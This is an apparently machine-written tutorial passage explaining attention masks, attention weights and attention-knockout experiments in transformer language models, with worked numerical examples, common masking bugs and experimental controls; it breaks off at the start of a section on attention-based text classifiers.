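# Attention masks and attention patterns over prompt tokens: what they show about how a language model uses its prompt

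## Tokens, attention weights and the causal mask

A transformer is a type of neural network. In a language model, it takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation is attention, through which each position in the sequence collects information from other positions. For every pair of positions, the model computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how large a share one position takes from the other. A separate table, the attention mask, determines which pairs may connect.

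Researchers use both attention weights and masks to study how a model uses its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Some read the weights, usually drawn as a coloured grid, to see where information came from. Others change the mask so that the model cannot read a chosen part of the prompt, and measure the effect on the answer. How far either method explains the answer depends on things the grid doesn't show, starting with what its rows and columns stand for.

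### From words to positions

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model processes each token as one unit, and a token's position is its place in the sequence. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones. The splits follow the statistics of text rather than its grammar. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might cut into "un", "h" and "appiness". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so two words take up four rows and four columns in the grid.

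How a word is split into tokens can change what the model predicts. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, forced the open model Llama 2-7B to process "advanced" in pieces, although the word is a single token in its vocabulary. With the split "ad" and "vanced", its next-token predictions stayed close to those for the intact word. With "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. Typing errors also force splits, because vocabularies rarely contain misspelt words.

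The sequence also contains tokens that the user didn't type. Many tokenizers put a start-of-sequence token before the text. Chat models need further markers because they receive a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares two models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's format encloses each user message in a pair of instruction tags, and the other's puts a marker before every message to show whose turn it is. Many formats also end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

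The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt, and in many chat formats that position holds part of the template rather than the last word of the question. Hugging Face warns that software can add the start token twice if it formats a chat and then tokenizes the result separately. The duplicate can hurt performance, and it shifts every later position by one, so a researcher who counted positions by hand would look at the wrong column of the attention matrix.

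### What one attention head computes

The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and units called attention heads then process these vectors. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the content to collect. The position that collects content is called the query position, and any position it may collect from is called a key position.

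The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. With the mask written out, it is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)

For one head and a prompt of N tokens, the symbols mean the following:

- Q is a table with N rows, and row i is the query vector of position i.
- K is a table of the same shape, and row j is the key vector of position j. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ is an N × N table with one score for each pair of positions.
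- d is the number of entries in each query or key vector (64 in the original transformer).
- M is the attention mask, an N × N table with 0 where the query position may read the key position and −∞ where it may not.
- softmax is a function that works on one row at a time. It exponentiates every entry and divides by the row's total.
- A is the attention pattern, the N × N table of attention weights. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the share that query position i gives to key position j.

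For a single query position, the head first takes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head then divides each score by √d. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and the softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one position, where the gradients used in training become extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to about 1.

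Next the head adds the mask to the scores, and the softmax turns the results into weights. A mask entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, while an entry of −∞ makes the weight 0, because the exponential of −∞ is 0.

This example uses the four tokens of "unhappiness" with a start token in front. The query position is the last token, "appiness", and the scores are invented.

| Key position | Scaled score | Exponentiated score | Weight |
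|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start token | 2.48 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 2, "un" | 1.39 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 3, "h" | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 4, "appiness" | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 20 | 1.00 |

Because the weights in a row always sum to 1, each weight depends on all the scores in that row. If the exponentiated score of the start token fell from 12 to 2, the total would drop to 10 and the weight on "un" would double to 0.40, even though its own score stayed the same. The fixed sum also means that a head cannot give zero weight to every position. In practice, much of the weight often falls on the first position, regardless of which token is there.

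The head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors. Suppose one entry of the value vector is 0.5 at the start token, 6 at "un", 2 at "h" and 4 at "appiness". The weighted sum is 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. More than half of it comes from "un", which has a weight of 0.20, and less than a sixth from the start token, which has a weight of 0.60. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which token a head reads is separable from what it takes from that token. Queries and keys determine which token the head reads. The value matrix and an output matrix applied at the end determine what it takes, which the attention pattern doesn't show.

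### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices and so its own attention pattern. Together the heads form an attention sublayer, which makes up one layer along with the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), that follows it. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention sublayer and six layers in each of its two halves; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Even six layers of eight heads produce 48 patterns for one sentence, so a model has no single attention pattern for a prompt.

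Neither sublayer overwrites the vector at a position. Geva and colleagues write the update, leaving out normalisation and bias terms, as

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here xᵢ(ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, aᵢ(ℓ) is what the attention sublayer adds and mᵢ(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

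Attention is the only one of these parts that connects one position with another. The initial lookup depends on one token and its place in the sequence. The MLP applies the same function to each position separately, and the additions in the formula above all take place within a single position i. A model without attention could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", after which "Obama" is a good guess even for a model with no layers. If a token at position 3 changes the model's answer at position 20, a chain of attention steps must have carried the information there. Experiments that block connections between positions rely on this.

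In standard transformers, information moves between token positions only through attention, but this is not true of every language model. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) calls this transfer of information "context-mixing" and names linear recurrence, in which a model updates a running summary token by token, as another way to achieve it. In a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, information could still move between positions through the recurrent layers if attention were blocked.

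### The causal mask

A model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token while it makes the prediction. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by setting the score of every forbidden connection to −∞ before the softmax. In a model that generates text from left to right, the forbidden connections are those from a position to any later one. The resulting table is the causal mask. For the four tokens of the example it looks like this, with query positions as rows and key positions as columns:

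| | start token | "un" | "h" | "appiness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start token** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **"un"** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **"h"** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **"appiness"** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax turns every −∞ into a weight of exactly 0, so the attention pattern is triangular. Some papers leave M out of the formula. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), for example, ends the sum at the current position instead, which is equivalent.

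Because of the causal mask, no token can attend to a later one in any layer. Adding text to the end of a prompt therefore doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. For example, the vector at "un" is the same whether or not "h" and "appiness" follow it, so the model can combine information from all three pieces only at "appiness" or later. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head.

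The order of a prompt matters for the same reason. If a document comes before a question, the model processes the document without any information about the question, and it can select what is relevant only at positions from the question onwards. If the question comes first, the positions in the document can attend to it.

BERT, an older model for analysing text used in much of the early research on attention, has no causal mask. Each token can attend to the tokens before and after it, so findings about where BERT's attention goes do not apply directly to models that generate text.

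### Two meanings of "attention mask"

Papers use "attention mask" for M and sometimes for the attention weights. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe training models to produce "deceptive attention masks", by which they mean manipulated attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) use "mask" in the same way when they describe that work in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

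The causal mask M depends only on the length of the sequence, so the software can build it before the model processes any tokens. A recipe and a contract of 200 tokens each get the same mask. The attention weights A measure how much each position reads from the positions M allows. The model computes these weights from the queries and keys, so they vary with the text, the head and the layer. An unmodified mask doesn't show what the model selected from a prompt, but it becomes informative when a researcher alters it and compares the model's answers before and after.

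The causal mask and the attention weights are easy to confuse in a picture, since both appear as triangles of the same size. The mask sets the upper half of an attention heatmap to zero, so those zeros are not evidence that the later tokens were irrelevant to the model. A weight close to 0 in the lower half means that the mask allowed the head to attend to that token, but the head gave it almost none of its attention.

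### What a weight in a late layer points to

Heatmaps usually label both axes with the prompt's tokens. These labels are accurate in the first layer, because the vector at each position still represents little besides the token there. From the second layer on, the vector also includes information that attention has brought in from earlier positions. If "appiness" gives "h" a weight of 0.15 in the second layer, the vector at "h" may already contain information about "un". Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they think the stream at one position often has room reserved for information about other tokens.

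Busigin and Pinter observed this mixing directly. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or", so that both words ended in the same token. Then, while the model processed "error", they replaced what the attention sublayer added at "or" with what it had added there for "poor". They did this only in layer 1, the second layer, since they count from 0. Near the end of the network, the vector at "or" now resembled the model's vector for "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this one replacement closed 53% of the gap between the untouched run and a full reconstruction of the other word, more than replacing any other single component did. A comparable replacement in ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6%.

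So a weight on "or" in layer 10 could point to the meaning of "poor" or to something else, and the heatmap would label it "or" in both cases. The weights in layer 1 would not have shown which it was either. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the queries, the keys or the attention patterns alone, almost nothing changed, because nearly the whole effect came through the value vectors of the preceding piece.

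In longer words, the last token evidently gets some of its information about the first through the tokens in between. Corrupting all of these middle tokens at once weakened the reconstruction at the last token by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Attention and MLPs played the same roles in all twelve models tested, from eight families. However, the researchers tested only English words that have their own token, and split those words artificially. Rare names and technical terms, which tokenizers normally split, have no whole-word token to compare against.

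Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model assembles split words by taking the vector at a word's last token and inserting it into a new prompt that instructed Llama 2-7B to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the complete word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words no layer worked, which may mean that the model never assembles them or that the test fails to detect it. They also compared attention weights. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a split word gave more weight to the tokens just before it than a single-token word did, and in later layers it gave less. Someone who inspects only later layers, such as those in the middle of the network, could therefore conclude that "un" hardly matters to "appiness", when earlier layers have already added information from "un" to the vector at "appiness".

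Brunner and colleagues ran 408 sentences through BERT to measure how much of each token remains at its own position in later layers. They estimated how strongly small changes in each input token would alter each later vector. The token's own share of the influence on the vector at its position had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. They concluded that this strong mixing calls into question reading an attention weight as one word attending to another.

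Their other results give the labels some support. The original token was usually the largest contributor to the vector at its position, though not for 18% of tokens in the sixth layer and 30% in the last two layers. A linear transformation could identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer vectors. These percentages are for BERT, where every position can draw on the whole sentence. In a causal model, the first position can draw only on its own token and the next few positions on only a few tokens, so the tokens' contributions must be distributed differently.

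The degree of mixing also seems to depend on the kind of word. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reports that the vectors of low-information words vary more from sentence to sentence than those of high-information words, and interprets this as a sign that low-information words accumulate more context. If that is right, a late-layer attention weight on a word like "of" is weaker evidence that the model is using the word itself than the same weight on a rare noun.

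## Building a mask that blocks chosen positions

The causal mask is seldom the only limit on what a position can read. Software adds other restrictions to handle batches, long texts and images, and a researcher can hide a phrase from the model by adding one more in the same form.

### Masks that ordinary software builds

The *Attention backends* page of Hugging Face's Transformers documentation lists ready-made functions for causal, two-way, sliding-window and chunked masks. The tables here have the same layout as the one for the causal mask.

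Padding comes from processing several prompts at once. All prompts in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens, and Modular's *Attention mask* describes the mask that stops the model from attending to them. In this example, two padding tokens precede the prompt "Good morning":

| | pad | pad | "Good" | "morning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pad** | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
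| **pad** | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **"Good"** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| **"morning"** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

Packing avoids padding by joining several short documents into one sequence. The mask then has to keep the documents apart, or the model would treat the second as a continuation of the first. With documents A and B of two tokens each, it looks like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
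| **A1** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **A2** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **B1** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| **B2** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

A chunked mask has the same shape, except that it cuts a single text into blocks of fixed length. A sliding-window mask instead lets each position read only the most recent ones, which saves computation on long texts. With a window of two positions:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
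|---|---|---|---|---|
| **token 1** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **token 2** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **token 3** | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **token 4** | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

Token 4 cannot read token 1 here, but information from token 1 can still reach it. Token 2 reads token 1 in the first layer, token 3 reads token 2 in the second, and token 4 reads token 3 in the third. A window of w positions lets information travel w − 1 positions per layer.

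Some models also let the positions in one part of the input read each other in both directions. That part may be an image, whose patches have no natural reading order, or a whole prefix that comes before the output. Two image patches followed by two words give this mask:

| | patch 1 | patch 2 | "What" | "colour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **patch 1** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **patch 2** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
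| **"What"** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **"colour"** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies π0.5, a robot-control model that uses two-way attention in its output. The model's input is a prefix of images and instructions, followed by 50 tokens for planned movements. The movement tokens can attend to the prefix and to each other, but the prefix cannot attend to them. With two-way attention, an earlier position can receive information from a later one, so a researcher has to look for routes in both directions.

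### From a phrase to a blocked connection

An attention knockout adds further −∞ entries to whatever mask the model already has. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, define it with two sets of positions: a target set T, which loses access, and a source set S, which T can no longer read. With the symbols of the attention formula, the pattern of an affected head becomes

A′ = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M + B)

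where Bᵢⱼ is −∞ if i is in T and j is in S, and 0 otherwise. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the tokenizer on the complete prompt, template markers included, and note the position of every token in the phrase. These are the key positions, S.
2. Choose the query positions, T. They might be the last prompt position alone, the tokens of the question, or every position after the phrase.
3. Choose the layers and heads. Researchers often block all heads, either in every layer or in a window of neighbouring layers.
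4. In those layers and heads, add −∞ to the score of every pair made of a position in T and a position in S.
5. Run the model again on the same prompt.
6. Compare the probability of the answer, the accuracy over many prompts, or the gap between the scores of two possible answers.

The choice of T and S determines which question the experiment can answer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists ten choices for a task in which each option has a name, a description and a marker token. Blocking attention from the marker to its own option's name tests whether the model reads the name at the marker. Blocking attention from the marker to the other options tests whether the model compares options directly at the markers. Blocking attention between the name and its description tests whether the model binds the two.

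S should contain every token that carries the information. *AtMan* (2023) explains predictions by suppressing attention to parts of the input. It gave better results when it suppressed tokens with similar vectors together than when it suppressed them one at a time. According to the paper, this suggests that information about one concept is spread over several tokens. In the split word "unhappiness", blocking only "un" would leave "appiness" unblocked, and by the middle layers the vector at "appiness" may represent the whole word.

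### What a knockout does to the other weights

In the "unhappiness" example, the last token's attention weights were 0.60 on the start token, 0.20 on "un", 0.15 on "h" and 0.05 on itself. If a knockout blocks its attention to "un", the exponentiated score of "un" drops from 4 to 0 and the total drops from 20 to 16. The remaining weights become 12/16 = 0.75, 3/16 = 0.1875 and 1/16 = 0.0625, each 25% larger than before.

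*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the general rule: masking inside the softmax gives the same result as setting the blocked weights to 0 afterwards and dividing the others by their sum. If query position i had given a total weight of bᵢ to the blocked positions, then each unblocked weight becomes

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / (1 − bᵢ)

This holds exactly in the first layer with a knockout. In later layers, the queries and keys also change because the vectors that produce them have changed.

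The disturbance therefore grows with the weight the blocked position used to receive, whether or not that position held anything useful. Blocking the start token, which has weight 0.60, would multiply the other three weights by 2.5. With the values used earlier (0.5 at the start token, 6 at "un", 2 at "h" and 4 at "appiness"), the head's output would rise from 2.0 to 4.25, although the start token had contributed only 0.3 of it. A wrong answer after that knockout would be weak evidence of what the start token contains. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) leaves the first position readable when it blocks the text before a named entity.

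Other ways of removing "un" give different results, shown here for the same head:

| Intervention on "un" | Start token | "un" | "h" | "appiness" | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Knockout: −∞ added to the score | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Weight set to 0 after the softmax | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Value set to 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
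| Key and value both set to 0 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Score multiplied by 0 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.29 |

Changing a weight from 0.20 to 0 after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but the row then sums to 0.80 and the head's output shrinks. *Not All Attention Is All You Need* (2021) describes masking before and after the softmax as forms of dropout, a training technique that removes connections at random. Dropout usually acts on the weights after the softmax, but the paper studies masking the scores before it.

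The rows with altered keys and values correspond to editing the model's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that the model doesn't have to recompute them while it generates an answer. Blanking an entry there affects every position that reads it later, so the researcher can't choose which query positions lose access. A position with a blank key also still receives attention, because its score is 0, whose exponential is 1, and "un" keeps a weight of 0.06. *AtMan* points out the same problem with multiplying a score by 0. If the score was negative, this would even raise the weight.

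Zheng and colleagues compared three edits to the first and last of π0.5's 50 movement tokens. Without any edit, the robot completed 45.2% of 250 simulated trials. All three edits had small effects. Masking the two tokens raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points, setting their values to 0 raised it by 2.8, and replacing their values with those from another starting scene lowered it by 3.6. Masking and zeroing test whether the model can do without the tokens' information. Replacement is a form of causal patching, which inserts internal states from a run on a different input, and it tests whether wrong information does harm.

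### Deleting the phrase instead

The simplest way to hide a phrase is to delete it from the prompt, but this also changes the positions of the tokens after it. Deleting a ten-token sentence moves every later token ten positions closer to the text before the sentence. Zheng and colleagues show that position alone can redirect attention. In the first layer of π0.5, at the middle stage of its calculation, the first and last movement tokens together received 7.6% of the attention that went to movement tokens, compared with the 4% they would have received if that attention had been spread evenly. The researchers then gave these two positions to tokens from the middle of the sequence, without changing any content. The original pair's share fell to 3.3%, and the tokens now at the two ends received 7.3%.

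Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, measured how much input length affects accuracy. They gave three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, one relevant image and up to five irrelevant ones. Five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Five black images of the same dimensions, which take up the same number of positions, lowered it by 3.2 points. About a quarter of the drop therefore came from the longer input rather than from the content of the extra images. Deleting the images would remove both effects, while blocking them keeps the length and positions unchanged.

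Deletion does have the advantage that the shorter prompt is usually still an ordinary prompt, provided the remaining text makes sense. Masking makes the model process text in which some positions can't attend to a particular phrase, which it doesn't normally do.

### Prompt processing and generation

A model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which Modular's *Causal masking* calls prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. A knockout during prefill can keep information in a document from reaching the question's positions. If the knockout begins only with generation, the model can still use whatever information those positions collected from the document during prefill.

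The model predicts the first answer token from the last prompt position during prefill, so a knockout that applies only to newly generated tokens can't affect it. If the answer is a single token, the knockout would have no effect on it, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model ignored the document.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked connections at both stages in π0.5 and another robot-control model, OpenVLA. During prefill they cut the attention between image and text tokens. During generation they stopped the movement tokens from reading the image. The success rates on one of their four test sets, with 200 trials each, were:

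| Condition | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 74.0% | 99.5% |
| Image and text separated during prefill | 0.0% | 71.5% |
| Image unreadable during generation | 32.5% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA still succeeded in about a third of trials when its movement tokens could not attend to the image, apparently because other positions had already picked up some of the information those tokens needed. π0.5 failed every trial with the same connections blocked, but performed fairly well when its text tokens had never attended to the image. Blocking attention at only one of these stages would have given a misleading picture of at least one model.

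The effect of a mask can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked a model to count objects in images. When the model answered immediately, preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy, but blocking the image from the positions that generate the answer made no observable difference. When the model first reasoned step by step, blocking the image during generation lowered accuracy.

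### A relay in three tokens

Information can reach the answer even if the final prompt position doesn't read it directly from the position where it entered the prompt. In a small invented example, the model has two layers with one head each, the prompt is "red car is", and the correct next token is "red". Each position has a number for how much information about the colour it holds, which starts at 1 for "red" and 0 for "car" and "is".

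In layer 1, "car" attends almost entirely to "red", and "is" attends to itself. The head copies the number from the attended position and adds it to the residual stream, so "car" now holds 1 and "is" still holds 0. In layer 2, "is" attends almost entirely to "car" and receives 1. The model then answers "red". Here "car" is a relay token, meaning a token that lies between the source and the answer and carries information from one to the other.

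| Blocked connection | "car" after layer 1 | "is" after layer 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | "red" |
| "is" reading "red", both layers | 1 | 1 | "red" |
| "car" reading "red", both layers | 0 | 0 | lost |
| "car" reading "red", layer 2 only | 1 | 1 | "red" |
| "is" reading "car", layer 2 | 1 | 0 | lost |

Blocking attention from "is" to "red" doesn't change the answer, because the model doesn't use that connection. Blocking attention from "car" to "red" in layer 1 removes the answer, because "car" can then attend only to itself and passes on a 0. Blocking the same connection in layer 2 has no effect, because "car" already holds a copy of the colour. A heatmap of layer 2 would show "is" attending to "car" and not to "red", although the answer came from "red".

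Trained models show similar differences. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) had BERT choose between verb forms such as "goes" and "go" to agree with an earlier noun. Accuracy fell by about 10% when they blocked attention to the noun from the verb's position, and by up to about 40% when they blocked it from every token. Blocking attention in only one layer had almost no effect in either case. Most of the information about number apparently reached the verb through other words, though some of those words, such as "a" or "these", can themselves indicate number.

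Huynh and colleagues found a wider gap for irrelevant images. In the middle layers of one model, stopping the position that produces the answer from reading these images repaired only 3% of the errors they had caused. Stopping all text tokens from reading them repaired 47%, and hiding the images from every other token repaired 56%.

Whether a relay matters can also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested four models that take audio input. Direct reads from the answer tokens to the audio were important for transcribing speech, but the models depended more on the route through the prompt's text tokens when answering questions about a recording. Blocking only the direct reads would have suggested that the models hardly needed the audio to answer those questions.

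### Errors that leave no warning

A mistake in the mask often produces a plausible result rather than an error message. One of the most common mistakes is using the wrong numbers. In many libraries, a padding mask uses 1 for tokens to keep and 0 for tokens to hide, but a mask that the software adds to the scores needs 0 for tokens to keep and −∞ for tokens to hide. Hugging Face warns that adding a 1/0 mask to the scores excludes nothing. In the "unhappiness" example, it would lower the weight on "un" from 0.20 to 0.08, which would look like a knockout with a weak effect.

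In true/false masks, True can have opposite meanings in different PyTorch components. According to *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, the documentation for one of PyTorch's attention functions, True means that a position takes part in attention. In the padding mask of MultiheadAttention, True means that the model must ignore the position. If a mask meant to hide a phrase is copied from one to the other unchanged, it hides everything except that phrase.

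Rows with every position blocked are another problem. This happens to padding rows, and to the first token of a prompt if a researcher stops it from reading itself. The softmax then has to divide 0 by 0. *Not All Attention Is All You Need* treats the result as equal weights of 1/n for all n positions. Software that uses a very large negative number instead of −∞ can behave this way, and the position may then read later tokens that the causal mask should hide. With a true −∞, the plain calculation gives an undefined value, which can spread through the following layers.

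Padding on the left also shifts the prompt. If the software puts three padding tokens before a five-token prompt, a phrase at positions 2 and 3 moves to positions 5 and 6, and a mask built from the unpadded prompt blocks the wrong tokens. The position numbers that the model receives can also be wrong if the software counts the padding. Rotary encoding, used in π0.5 and many language models, depends on the distance between two tokens, so a uniform shift does little harm. A model that learned a separate vector for each absolute position is more sensitive to the shift.

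Fast attention code avoids storing the full table of weights, so PyTorch's function returns only the head's output. A researcher therefore can't inspect the weights to confirm that the blocked entries are 0. Hugging Face lists two fast implementations in its Transformers library, FlashAttention 2 and FlexAttention, that don't accept a custom mask table. It also warns that if a user adds a new attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask. *Causal masking hint*, an answer on the PyTorch forum, describes a case in which the software overrides the user's mask when the user doesn't request the weights.

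The custom mask that Hugging Face documents applies the same table to every head, while PyTorch's lower-level function accepts a different table for each head. To block one head or one layer, a researcher usually has to change the attention code.

A start token or template marker shifts the token count, so a span can easily be off by one. Missing the last token of a name is especially harmful, because the model often combines information from the whole name at that position. Printing the text of the selected tokens before each run catches most of these mistakes.

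*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* includes a check that can catch many masking errors at once. In a causal model, an entity can't influence the answer if no later position can read its tokens in any layer. With all these connections blocked, changing the entity had no effect. If changing the entity still has any effect in this test, either the mask isn't reaching the attention code or the entity's token span is wrong.

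### Measuring the effect

Accuracy is the easiest measure to explain. Osaka and colleagues subtract the accuracy with the knockout from the accuracy without it, so a positive number means that blocking did harm. For error rates, Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number still means harm. But accuracy can miss large changes. Suppose the model's logits (its scores before the final softmax) are 9 for "Paris" and 5 for "Rome", and a knockout changes them to 7 and 6. Accuracy stays the same because "Paris" is still the top answer, but "Paris" has gone from about 55 times as likely as "Rome" to less than 3 times as likely.

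The gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, measures this change. It falls from 4 to 1. The probability of "Paris" would also fall, but it depends on every other token in the vocabulary, including ones unrelated to the question.

To compare prompts with different gaps, researchers can express the loss as a share of the largest loss they would expect. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did this for a model that switches from English to French after a particular Latin phrase. They compared the average scores of French and English tokens in three runs: an undisturbed one, one with the phrase corrupted, and one with a single internal component altered. Their measure is equivalent to

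loss (%) = 100 × (G_clean − G_changed) / (G_clean − G_corrupt)

where G is the gap in each run. If the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" were 0 without the relevant information, the fall from 4 to 1 would be a loss of 75%. A value above 100% means that the change pushed the model past the point it reaches without the information.

Huynh and colleagues tested masks on two separate groups of questions, because a single average can hide changes in both directions. The model answered the first group correctly until irrelevant images were added, and the second group correctly with or without them. A mask that stopped text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images repaired 47% of the answers in the first group and broke 5% of those in the second. Another mask, which stopped image tokens from attending to the preceding input, repaired 10% and broke 57%. Because this mask broke so many correct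 answers, its results are poor evidence about how irrelevant images cause errors.

A loss of zero doesn't prove that the model didn't use the blocked connection. Osaka and colleagues point out that changes in individual answers may cancel out, and that other routes may compensate for the blocked one.

### Controls

Every knockout changes the model's calculation, so some loss would be unsurprising whichever tokens the researcher chose. The usual control blocks random spans with as many tokens as the phrase, but the location of those spans also matters. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) acknowledges this kind of problem in an experiment that inserted extra tokens into text. The experiment placed the tokens of interest at boundaries in the text and the control tokens at random positions, so part of the difference in results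 may be due to position.

The renormalisation formula is a reason to match the spans by attention weight as well as by token count. Blocking a phrase that receives 0.60 of the weight multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, while blocking a control span of the same length that receives 0.05 multiplies them by only about 1.05.

*Deneb-Vritra* uses controls that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. Shi and colleagues did something similar during generation. Hiding the instruction from π0.5's movement tokens lowered success by 1.3 points, while hiding the image lowered it by 95.9 points, so blocking attention doesn't always break the model. But *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* reports that random controls can also do harm, so the loss from blocking the phrase has to be compared with the loss from random controls rather than with zero.

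When Zheng and colleagues replaced the values of the first and last movement tokens in π0.5, success fell by 3.2 to 7.2 points. As a control, they replaced the values of two other movement tokens, and success fell by 28.4 points. The robot carries out only the first five movements of each plan. Both control tokens were among those five but the last token was not, which may explain part of the difference.

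Researchers also tend to test only items that the model answers correctly when undisturbed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the effect of a knockout is hard to interpret if the answer was already wrong. But with this selection, accuracy starts at 100% and can only go down, so random variation between runs looks like damage. Two runs of the unedited π0.5 disagreed on 7 to 11% of trials because some calculations on graphics processors don't come out exactly the same each time. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each edit with a baseline from the same run.

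The model was never trained with all connections to one phrase blocked and the rest intact, although dropout may have removed scattered connections during training. A wrong answer can therefore mean either that the model lacked the information or that the knockout produced internal states it couldn't process properly. No control fully removes this difficulty.

When Shi and colleagues separated image and text during prefill, π0.5's success on their hardest test set fell from 93.5% to 0%. When they also stopped the movement tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. Missing information alone is hard to accept as the explanation, since the second block removed even more information. The text tokens, processed without the image, may have misled the movement tokens that read them. On the other three test sets, the additional block brought no improvement.

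## Text classifiers and the dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, three pairs of researchers published conflicting answers on whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. They experimented on text classifiers, which assign a text to a category such as "positive review" or "negative review". Most of these models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer rather than transformers (*The elephant in the interpretability room*, 2020). The results therefore don't apply directly to today's language models.

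### A classifier with one attention layer

The typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text one token at a time, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. At each token t it produces a vector hₜ, the hidden state, which can contain information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer computes one weight αₜ for each hidden state and adds the hidden states up in those proportions. For a yes/no decision, the model then turns the sum into a probability:

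ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), with sₜ = θ · hₜ
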